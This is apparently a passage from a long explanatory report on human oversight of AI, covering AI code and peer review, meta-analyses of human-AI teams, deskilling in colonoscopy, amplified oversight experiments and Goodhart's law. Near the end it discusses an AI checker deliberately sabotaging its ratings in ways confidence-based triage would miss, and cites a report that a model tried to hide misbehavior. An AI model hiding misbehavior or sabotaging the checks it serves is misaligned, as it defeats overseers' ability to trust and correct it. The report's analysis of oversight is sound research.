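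This company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it. AI-written code often gets little review in open-source projects too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61 percent of agents' changes to popular projects had no recorded review, and that other agents were the only reviewers for 59 percent of the rest. Maintainers may have looked at some of these changes without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, people reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, but less than 30 percent of those from people who run fleets of agents.

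Anthropic is further along this path than most companies. It reports that its own model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Staff opinions differ, but many think Claude's code was worse than human code at the company in late 2025 and is now about as good. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it. It expects human review to then slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude produces it.

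The reviews that remain may also get worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one agent request after another stop paying attention. It also cites evidence that experienced developers assume code is correct if it passes its tests. That would make human review least useful for finding the faults that tests miss.

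### Machines that review code

AI code reviewers are improving quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. An AI agent reviewed each change without any hint that it contained a bug, and was credited with finding the bug if it was among the agent's top five comments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 percent of the bugs, compared with 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

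Claude Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught in the original review, and 64.2 percent of those discovered only after the project had merged the change. The model and the human reviewers each found bugs that the other missed, which a human-AI team needs to outperform both of its members. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, however, so it doesn't measure how much time programmers would waste on wrong comments.

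Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 changes from one large company's private code, where the agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent. Finding bugs there more often requires knowledge of the wider project that isn't visible in the change itself. Agents also did worse on large changes and on bugs whose cause lay elsewhere in the code, and they sometimes accepted a misleading description of what a change did.

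Shen and colleagues set a harder test, using only changes that had already passed SWE-bench's tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. Of these, 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a manual check. The best model accepted 45 percent of the wrong changes, even at high effort. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected about 9 percent of the correct ones.

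At those rates, a single AI reviewer helps but leaves many errors. Suppose 600 changes pass their tests and 100 of them are wrong, about the proportion that the stricter tests found for Django. The reviewer rejects 55 of the wrong changes and 43 of the 500 correct ones. It is right in 55 of its 98 rejections, just enough to satisfy the majority rule from the first section. Of the 502 changes it accepts, 45 are still wrong, or one in eleven, down from one in six before review.

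Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product relies on AI review, which makes the unflattering result more credible. But Shen and colleagues also found that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the problem description may not require the behavior that the stricter test checks, so some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable decisions. People had trouble judging which code was correct even in this experiment, and the researchers had to correct 11 of the 90 labels.

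Giving people AI reviews hasn't clearly solved the problem. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. Results were similar for radiologists who saw an AI's predictions.

At Anthropic, an AI reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code before it is merged. The company studied the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service and estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them. That is a real gain, since some very good engineers had missed all of these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two thirds.

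### Amodei's prediction

As Infobae describes it, the prediction is that machines will eventually need no supervision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI already writes nearly all the code, and human review is declining, as the prediction implies.

But the company cut back on review because people couldn't keep up, which doesn't show that their reviews had stopped helping. In chess, anyone could compare a centaur's results with an engine's, but none of these studies compares similar changes with and without a human reviewer and follows them long enough to count the faults. A company could do this by letting a random sample of routine changes skip human review, and then tracking bugs, outages and security holes for a year or two.

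Amodei is probably right that people will soon stop reading most routine changes. AI reviewers gained 24 percentage points in five months, and unlike in medicine or bail decisions, a software team can often undo a bad change within minutes. When mistakes are that easy to undo, a reviewer who seldom finds one isn't worth the delay. Review is worth the delay for a change that could leak customers' records or delete a database, since nobody can reverse the harm. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani similarly argues that the amount of review a change needs depends almost entirely on how much damage it could do.

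There is much less evidence that supervision as a whole will become unnecessary. Someone still has to decide which features are worth having, which requirements the tests should cover, and what an agent may access or change while trying to pass them. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, but reports progress. In 129 research sessions where a person had made a poor choice, Anthropic's best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for its best model the previous November. The comparison favors the model because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor and used another Claude model as the judge.

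Companies under pressure to ship will probably keep reducing human review whether or not it helps. Amodei's prediction could therefore come true before anyone has established that reducing review is safe.

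## Reviewing scientific papers

Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor usually asks two or three specialists whether the work is sound and worth publishing. Peer review, like code review, mixes questions that have right answers, such as whether a medical trial assigned its patients at random, with matters of judgment, such as whether the trial was worth running. In October 2026, one research team compared AI models with human reviewers at finding known errors, and another compared them at writing good reviews. The AI models won both comparisons by a wide margin, but only the error-finding test had an answer key.

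### Planted errors in medical trials

Researchers test how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in papers, because nobody knows how many errors a typical paper already contains. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers read reports of medical trials without knowing that the researchers had inserted mistakes, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. On average, the reviewers found 27 percent of the inserted mistakes.

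Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his colleagues gave the same three reports to 15 language models. Geekweek, a Polish technology site, reports that none of the models had special training in reviewing medical papers. The weakest found just over half of the errors, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 percent. Average review times ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes across the models.

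The models might have seen the 2008 reports in training, so the team also tested them on 58 trials published in 2026, most of which appeared after the models' training ended. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the originals. Opus 5.5 found 99 percent of the errors in this set.

According to the Russian science journalist Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, both sets contained the same 14 types of error. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored each review against a fixed answer key without being told who had written the review. Anthropic makes both judges and the winning model, but the judges only had to decide whether a review mentioned a particular error, and a person could easily check a sample of those decisions. The shared developer would be a serious problem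 if the judges had instead been choosing the review they liked best.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Science that the gap between the models and the human reviewers is somewhat unfair because a language model won't stop looking for errors. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so a reviewer who found one fatal flaw could recommend rejection and stop reading. The models could also apply standards for running trials that many researchers had not yet adopted in 2008.

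Journals also rely on more than one reviewer. If each reviewer independently finds 27 percent of the errors, three together will find 61 percent (1 − 0.73³). Matching Opus 5.5 would take about ten reviewers. Real groups would probably do worse, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious mistakes. The models are therefore probably better at this task, but nobody can say by how much until present-day reviewers try to list every error in the 58 newer reports.

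The models also flagged problems 14 to 29 percent of the time in reports without planted errors. Some of these problems may have been real, since published papers contain mistakes. The most common one, flagged even in trials from leading medical journals, was that the results didn't adequately support the conclusions.

Even a modest rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when real errors are uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 trial reports have a particular fault. A model finds 96 of them but wrongly flags 14 percent of the other 900, or 126 reports. Only 43 percent of its warnings are right, so an editor who rejected every report it flagged would mostly reject reports without the fault.

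### The same model without an answer key

In November 2026, a widely shared post on X claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The post described an audit of 50,000 papers, but most got only a quick check for things like plagiarism and chatbot text. The 872 reported errors came from a closer look at 659 papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) objects that many of them were the model's own errors.

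Durrett is a computer scientist, so he asked Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the model's claims about papers Torrey already knew. The first was about a 2015 paper on how the chemical makeup of galaxies changes over time, which reported that its simulations matched observations. Torrey had co-written a paper that criticized this finding, but he thought it was backed by evidence and perhaps generous rather than wrong. The model's suggested correction relied heavily on a calibration method that astronomers generally avoid.

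Torrey checked only a handful of claims, too few to show how many of the 872 are wrong, but his verdicts are a good reason not to apply the 96 percent figure to other fields. Medical trials follow strict procedures, and departures are fairly easy to recognize. In the astrophysics paper, the disagreement was over how strongly the authors could state a conclusion, and a model with no answer key had treated a debatable choice of words as a mistake.

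Durrett adds that human experts quickly saw that these errors weren't real. As with proofs, checking a specific criticism of a paper may be much easier than finding the fault. That suggests reviewers should spend less time searching for common errors and more time rejecting bad criticisms.

### Comparing whole reviews

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), Gary King and Steven Worthington asked which of two reviews was better as a whole. Both work at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which runs rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review other academics' drafts before they go to a journal. The study used 134 human reviews of 124 drafts, written between 2019 and 2026. The reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

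Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each draft under two conditions. In one, it received the same instructions as the human reviewers and had no tools. In the other, it received a prompt written for it and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews. It first decided which topics were relevant to each paper, so that a paper without figures would not get a score for figures, and then compared the reviews on those topics.

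Times Higher Education reports that the AI judge ranked the AI review above the human one in 100 percent of pairs. Three former editors of leading journals ranked the reviews in 10 randomly selected pairs and preferred the AI review 87 percent of the time. If each editor judged all 10 pairs, that is 26 of 30 judgments. This is a small sample, and three opinions about the same pair are less informative than opinions about three different pairs.

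King and Worthington had little reason to want this result. King said they had expected to find good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer would now have to change what it does. They also report that the AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews did. The finding on incorrect claims is their closest to the planted-error test, because someone can check a claim about a manuscript against the manuscript.

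Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors who didn't know which reviews were written by AI rated the AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The better result for AI in the Harvard study may come from a stronger model or different criteria.

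### What the judges were judging

Both the AI judge and the former editors compared the reviews using criteria from rapidPeer, which asks reviewers to be comprehensive, to write at least a page and a half, and to help the author revise. A model that reads the last table as carefully as the first paragraph has an advantage at being comprehensive.

Musgrave, an academic who reviews for journals himself, objects that the best human reviews pick out the few points that matter most, rather than listing every small fault, and help editors and authors reach a decision. Suppose one reviewer writes only that the main result disappears when the author leaves out a single country, while another makes twenty sensible suggestions but misses this. The longer review would probably win on most of rapidPeer's topics, though the short one would be far more useful to an editor. The 2008 reviewers who stopped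 at the first fatal flaw were acting on a similar view of what a review is for.

Musgrave also complains that the judges couldn't see the papers, so they may have rewarded form over substance. The AI judge did make the overall ranking from the reviews alone. But Musgrave seems to go too far when he claims that the study had no test to separate form from substance. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style in case the judge preferred AI prose, and they checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. They report that the AI won in every analysis. Still, these precautions can't correct for anything the criteria left out.

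A machine judge can't settle what a good review is, even if it applies its criteria perfectly. Rust's judges had a list of errors that his team knew were in the reports, but GPT-5.5 had no such list, because no fact about a manuscript determines how to weigh a bold idea against a weak statistical test. Its unanimous verdict is strong evidence that the AI reviews fit rapidPeer's criteria better, as GPT-5.5 interpreted them. Agreement from ten more judge models wouldn't show that these were the right criteria. Those models might also tend to favor the same reviews, since AI companies train their models on much of the same text.

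Human editors have a better claim to say what journals need, but they can disagree too, and no ground truth shows which of them is mistaken. As with bail decisions, a machine can do better than humans on the aims that were measured and worse on those that weren't. King and Worthington say they didn't measure how much the reviews improved the papers. A journal could test this by giving some authors an AI review and others a human one, then asking experts to compare the revised papers without knowing which kind of review each had received. Even then, editors who prize originality and editors who prize careful methods might choose different winners.

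### An editor without routine reviewers

King and Worthington suggest several policies for journals, and consider the most realistic to be that some journals stop using human reviews routinely. The author would run the journal's official AI prompt on the paper, then submit the paper with the resulting review and a written response to it. The editor could generate another AI review with a private prompt, and would ask a human reviewer only when it seemed necessary. The editor would still decide whether to publish.

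King imagines this much faster process taking a week and a half. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, has reason to want faster review, because his own paper proposing a role for AI in peer review had by then been in review for more than six months. But he calls the Harvard study a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help improve papers, and argues that deciding what to publish still takes an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts.

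His distinction fits how rapidPeer works. The service tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a specific standard. The study therefore compared advice to authors and offers little evidence about which papers a journal should accept.

Much also depends on what the editor can judge alone. If an author replied that the AI's main criticism was mistaken, Torrey could settle the dispute because he knew the field, but the editor of a broad journal has expert knowledge of the subject in only a small share of submissions. An editor who recognizes this will ask for a human review, though one with hundreds of submissions waiting may accept whichever side writes more convincingly. So the proposal keeps a person in charge of every decision without ensuring that the person knows enough to make it well.

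Journals could test changes to their review process before adopting them. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a discussion paper in a management journal, argues that journals need to govern their use of AI deliberately and that finding a good procedure will take substantial experimentation. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which the computer scientist James Zou and his collaborators gave human reviewers AI assistance on roughly 20,000 reviews. Zou finds that AI is excellent at spotting gaps but that judgment calls still need people. A journal could similarly assign some submissions at random to an editor without reviewers, then count the corrections and retractions in later years.

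### Uniform standards

AI reviews may help individual authors even if science as a whole suffers. King and Worthington themselves warn of this, citing studies in which AI favored conventional, majority ideas. If every author revises in response to the same model, papers may drift toward the same arguments even as each becomes a little clearer.

Official prompts add a political problem, because the people who already run the journal will usually write them. Musgrave describes the fear that their current views of good research would become permanent. For example, a political science journal whose prompt asks for a causal estimate would find fault with every historical essay it received. Authors can at least read and criticize a written standard, which they can't do with a reviewer's private tastes, but the standard may suit the editors who have the power to change it.

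Authors will also adapt to any fixed standard. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that no small, stable set of signals can pick out good science. When journals turn useful habits into universal requirements, authors put their effort into displaying rigor and neglect work that earns no credit, such as better theory. With an official prompt, authors could revise their papers and resubmit them to the model until it found no more faults. The editor's private prompt would make this harder. Deliberate deception is another risk, as *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports.

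The models also belong to a few companies. King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what is good science. If many journals used the same model, an ordinary update could change what they all criticize on the same day, even if the company didn't mean to interfere. Journals could avoid this by running open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. In Rust's test, those models found 66 to 89 percent of the errors, so a journal would give up some accuracy for its independence.

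Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* makes a more basic objection. A peer takes part in the same disputes as the author, and an author can question and persuade a human reviewer. The essay is less convincing when it dismisses AI reviews as surface imitation, since a model that catches faulty randomization has found a real error whether or not it cares about the result. But a model can't answer to an author whose paper the journal rejected, and someone still has to.

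### How often human reviewers disagree

The best reply to these objections is that human review has most of the same faults. King and Worthington cite research on reviewers who favor certain authors and methods, resist unorthodox findings and miss major errors. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which investigators put nine significant errors into trial manuscripts. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

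Reviewers also disagree about whether a paper is good. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined the results of 48 studies of agreement between reviewers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.17. In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, roughly a quarter. Because both committees rejected most papers, these disagreements meant that each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted.

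Anyone who defends human review as a reliable measure of quality has to explain these results. A single AI model might well be more consistent without being more accurate. Disagreement between reviewers also has a benefit, because an author whose paper is rejected can try another journal. Suppose an original but odd paper has a 30 percent chance of acceptance at any one journal. If three journals judge it independently, the chance that at least one will accept it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. If all three use the same model with similar prompts, their verdicts will nearly always match, and the chance stays close to 30 percent.

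Bad papers benefit from second chances too, so journals have to weigh the good papers that uniform review would shut out against the bad ones that varied review would let in. They could use AI to check for common errors, where consistency helps everyone, and still send unusual papers to people who disagree with one another. An editor could do this under King and Worthington's proposal, provided that "only when necessary" includes papers the AI review found odd as well as those it found wrong.

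## Experiments on people who check stronger machines

An editor who overrules an AI review often never learns whether that corrected a mistake or introduced one. Researchers can find out in experiments where they know the right answers, by scoring the person, the AI and the two together. In these experiments, people usually do better with AI than without it. But when the AI is better than the person, the two together usually do worse than the AI by itself.

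### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored people alone, an AI alone and a combination of the two. These yielded 370 effect sizes, which measure how much better or worse the combination did.

They compared each combination with whichever partner did better alone. Many studies test only whether people do better with AI than without it. But a hospital that could let a program decide alone needs to know whether adding a doctor would improve on the program's decisions.

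The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy and quality, so the team converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

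| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better partner, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

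The result depended heavily on which partner was better alone, as two experiments show. Both had the same design, drew participants from the same pool, and used an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 percent of the time alone, hardly better than guessing, and 69 percent with the AI's advice, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. In the other, people classified images of birds and were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

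Both tasks left room for improvement. If the people and the AI made unrelated errors, at least one would have been right on about 88 percent of the reviews and 95 percent of the birds. The participants achieved most of the possible gain on the birds and none on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. People who are nearly guessing will sometimes be right when the AI is wrong, but they can't tell when. If they overrode the AI on one review in five, for example, the four-point loss would mean the AI had been right on 60 percent of those reviews, which fails the override rule.

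The gain in creating content is much less certain. The estimate comes from only 34 effect sizes, and the true average could be zero, although the difference between creating content and making decisions is statistically significant. The gain is also less relevant to oversight, because a person who writes a story with an AI's help contributes to the work as well as checking it.

The averages combine very different experiments, all on tasks whose results researchers could score. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamined the same studies and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Trained reviewers might therefore do better. Many of the experiments measured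 only overall accuracy, which doesn't reflect how much harm each error does.

### Newer experiments

Vaccaro and her two colleagues have now repeated their analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and still find the loss. Their earlier analysis had given some reason to think it might disappear as AI changed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that they found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

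Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual experiments, so these results don't show that the loss has grown since 2024.

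AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from another company checked further samples. That agent agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 percent of those about full papers. These checks are too small to rule out systematic errors. The analysis also excludes work that has not yet passed peer review, which means few of its experiments can have used models from late 2026.

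Experiments in which people and AI did different parts of a task had better results than the rest. The earlier analysis included only three such experiments and could not establish a gain. The newer one finds a statistically significant advantage, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not be the cause.

### Why people override the wrong cases

People can misuse a machine's advice by accepting it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). The same person can do both. Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reviewer accepts 15 of its 20 errors and rejects 10 of its 80 right answers. The reviewer has corrected 5 errors and added 10, so the score falls to 75. Telling this reviewer to trust the AI more would save some right answers but also let more errors through.

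Experts can trust a machine too little as well as too much. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave an AI's evidence much less weight than it deserved, and most of the bail judges overrode a risk tool in ways that increased misconduct.

When and how people receive an AI's advice can lead them to trust it too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own. An explanation can add to this undue trust by making a wrong answer sound convincing. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, studies that gave explanations together with feedback on the outcomes tended to show gains, while those that gave explanations alone tended to show losses. Perhaps people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out which answers were wrong.

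People also tend to pay less attention when a machine is usually right. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems the automation hadn't reported, or followed its faulty prompts. It gives an error rate of around 55 percent, even when the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

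Reviewers may have a sensible reason to check less closely as a machine improves. Suppose a reviewer notices 90 percent of a machine's errors and wrongly objects to 5 percent of its correct outputs. If the machine is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer raises 180 justified objections and 40 mistaken ones. If it is wrong in only 10, the same reviewer raises 9 justified objections and about 50 mistaken ones. A reviewer who learns that most of their objections are now mistaken will reasonably object less often, and then has little reason to keep looking closely.

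Requiring people to check everything doesn't solve the problem. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many went through the answers one by one and found this frustrating and ineffective.

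### Loss of skill

A reviewer may also lose skill because the machine does the work that used to provide practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. Operators of a highly automated system rarely have to intervene, so they are least prepared when they must. The World Economic Forum essay applies the argument to AI and concludes that better systems can weaken human oversight.

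The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, they used it on some days and not on others.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

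With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 22.4 percent without it in the same months. The rate with AI was no better than the rate before they started using it. If the doctors had lost skill, trials that compare colonoscopies with and without AI could exaggerate its benefit, because using AI would have made the doctors worse at working without it.

The study was observational, however, and the number of procedures rose at the same time from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022 and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that a heavier workload could have reduced detection. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and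 suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and their results afterward did not differ significantly from their results before.

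The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive, because its margin of error allows for a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, also describes a reassuring signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. So it is plausible that overseeing AI erodes the skills that oversight requires, but the evidence is weak.

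It also applies mainly where checking takes the same skill as doing the work. For example, a doctor who has become bad at finding growths will miss the ones the program misses. But the physicists who checked the formal statement of the Yang–Mills result didn't need to be able to prove it.

The World Economic Forum essay recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practice flying without autopilot. The Polish doctors already had such practice, since they performed almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If their skill declined, that much practice was not enough to prevent it.

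### Using AI to help the checker

Amplified oversight means using AI to help people judge AI output, including output from systems that may outperform them. For example, an AI critic can point out possible flaws, or two AIs can argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. Researchers hope that judging a criticism is easier than finding the flaw, as it seemed to be in the astrophysics audit.

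Results so far are mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, cites a critic called CriticGPT that outperformed individual people, but a person working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debates between AIs have helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

Jain and his colleagues combined two methods. They gave people only the cases on which the AI was unsure, and tested which kinds of AI help made people more accurate on them. This is the fact-checking experiment from the first section, in which accuracy rose from 87.7 percent for the AI alone to 91.3 percent.

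### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. Skilled human raters had already established the right answers. For each sentence, the AI checker made 50 attempts, each time splitting the sentence into claims, searching the web, selecting quotations as evidence, and giving its reasoning and a verdict. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of attempts that reached that verdict. If 31 of the 50 verdicts were "accurate", it answered "accurate" with 62 percent confidence.

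People took over the 280 sentences, about 15 percent of the total, on which the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of these, while the majority vote of people recruited online was right on 71.3 percent. This 10.8-point improvement adds about 1.6 points across all the sentences, which explains the rise to 89.3 percent without any help for the people.

This method does not correct the AI's confident mistakes. The published percentages work out to about 236 AI errors, about 125 of them on sentences that no person took over. Even in the best version of the experiment, these made up roughly three quarters of the remaining errors, and better reviewers could not have reduced them. KataGo's games show how serious this could be elsewhere, since the engine was often 99 percent sure of winning just before it lost.

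The team also chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences it used to measure the improvement, so the gain from dividing the cases might be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

### Which kinds of help misled people

The team then showed different groups different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. The table gives the accuracy of individual people, not majority votes. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from the accuracy of people without help.

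| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| The AI's verdict | More accurate | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Less accurate |
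| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Less accurate |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest displays helped people most when the AI was right, but they also led people to rely on it too much when it was wrong. Only the quotations helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. They gave people the results of the AI's search but left them to reach their own conclusions. The opposing arguments didn't mislead people, but they didn't help either, perhaps because there was so much text that people ignored it.

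This benefit disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, people without help were right on 82.7 percent of all sentences, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. Dividing the cases still worked, with a combined accuracy of 90.3 percent. But the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate. Practice may also explain some of the earlier rise to 91.3 percent, because that test was open to people who had taken part before.

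Practice therefore seems to have helped at least as much as the AI did, although the most able participants may have been the most likely to return. The experiment can't show whether practice without AI works best, because many people in the pool had practiced with AI help.

### Whether people will remain necessary

*Human-AI Complementarity* gives three reasons to expect that people will still be needed when AI checkers are better overall. One is that people may keep knowledge or abilities that AI lacks, and may be harder to fool. In the experiment, people had such an advantage over one AI checker on about 15 percent of the sentences. A better checker might leave people a smaller share, or make mistakes that its confidence doesn't reveal. The KataGo case supports the idea that people can resist some tricks that fool a machine, but it took a program to find the trick used against KataGo.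 The claim that people will keep such advantages is a forecast, and the outcome could differ by field.

Another reason is that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. This argument is good when people describe their own preferences and understand what they are choosing, but much weaker when someone is paid to rate answers on behalf of others. The rater has to guess what other people want, and an AI might guess better. The argument therefore supports continuing to ask people what they want, especially as their values change, but it does not require anyone to review each output.

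The third reason is that an advanced AI might deliberately sabotage its ratings. This is the strongest of the three because it would still apply if the AI were more accurate than every human reviewer. A system that can give the right answer may not always give it, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide misbehavior.

But dividing cases by the AI's confidence would be a poor defense against sabotage. A checker that gave the same false verdict in all 50 attempts would have a confidence of 100 percent, so the sentence would never reach a person. People would have to choose some cases without relying on the AI, for example at random. If they read a random 5 percent of the sentences, they would probably miss any one false verdict, but they would almost certainly see at least one if there were 100. They would also need a way to find the right answer without the AI's help.

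Jain and his colleagues argue that if AI alone consistently outperforms teams of humans and AI, there is little reason to keep people in most decisions. That is reasonable for output review if accuracy is the only aim. But they also say that human oversight under the EU's AI Act requires people and AI to do better together than either does alone. This goes too far, because Article 14 also covers the power to stop a system. People who would make the AI's individual answers worse can still discover from a random sample that it has become unreliable, and switch it off.

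## When the stated objective leaves something out

People who judge a system by its overall results have to measure the right results. Often they can't measure what they want, so they give the system a measurable proxy. Software tests stand in for good code, a formal theorem stands in for the question a mathematician meant to ask, and missed court dates stood in for everything a bail judge might care about. If the proxy leaves something out, a system can serve people worse as it gets better at pursuing the proxy.

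### Goodhart's law

Once people aim for a high score on a measure, the score becomes a worse guide to what they wanted to know. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the law with a small example. A program can give three answers to a question. A scoring system rates each answer, but 40 percent of the score depends on something irrelevant, such as a confident tone.

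| Answer | How often the program gives it | Real quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks useful, because it ranks the two common answers correctly. Now suppose the program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The averages then work out as follows:

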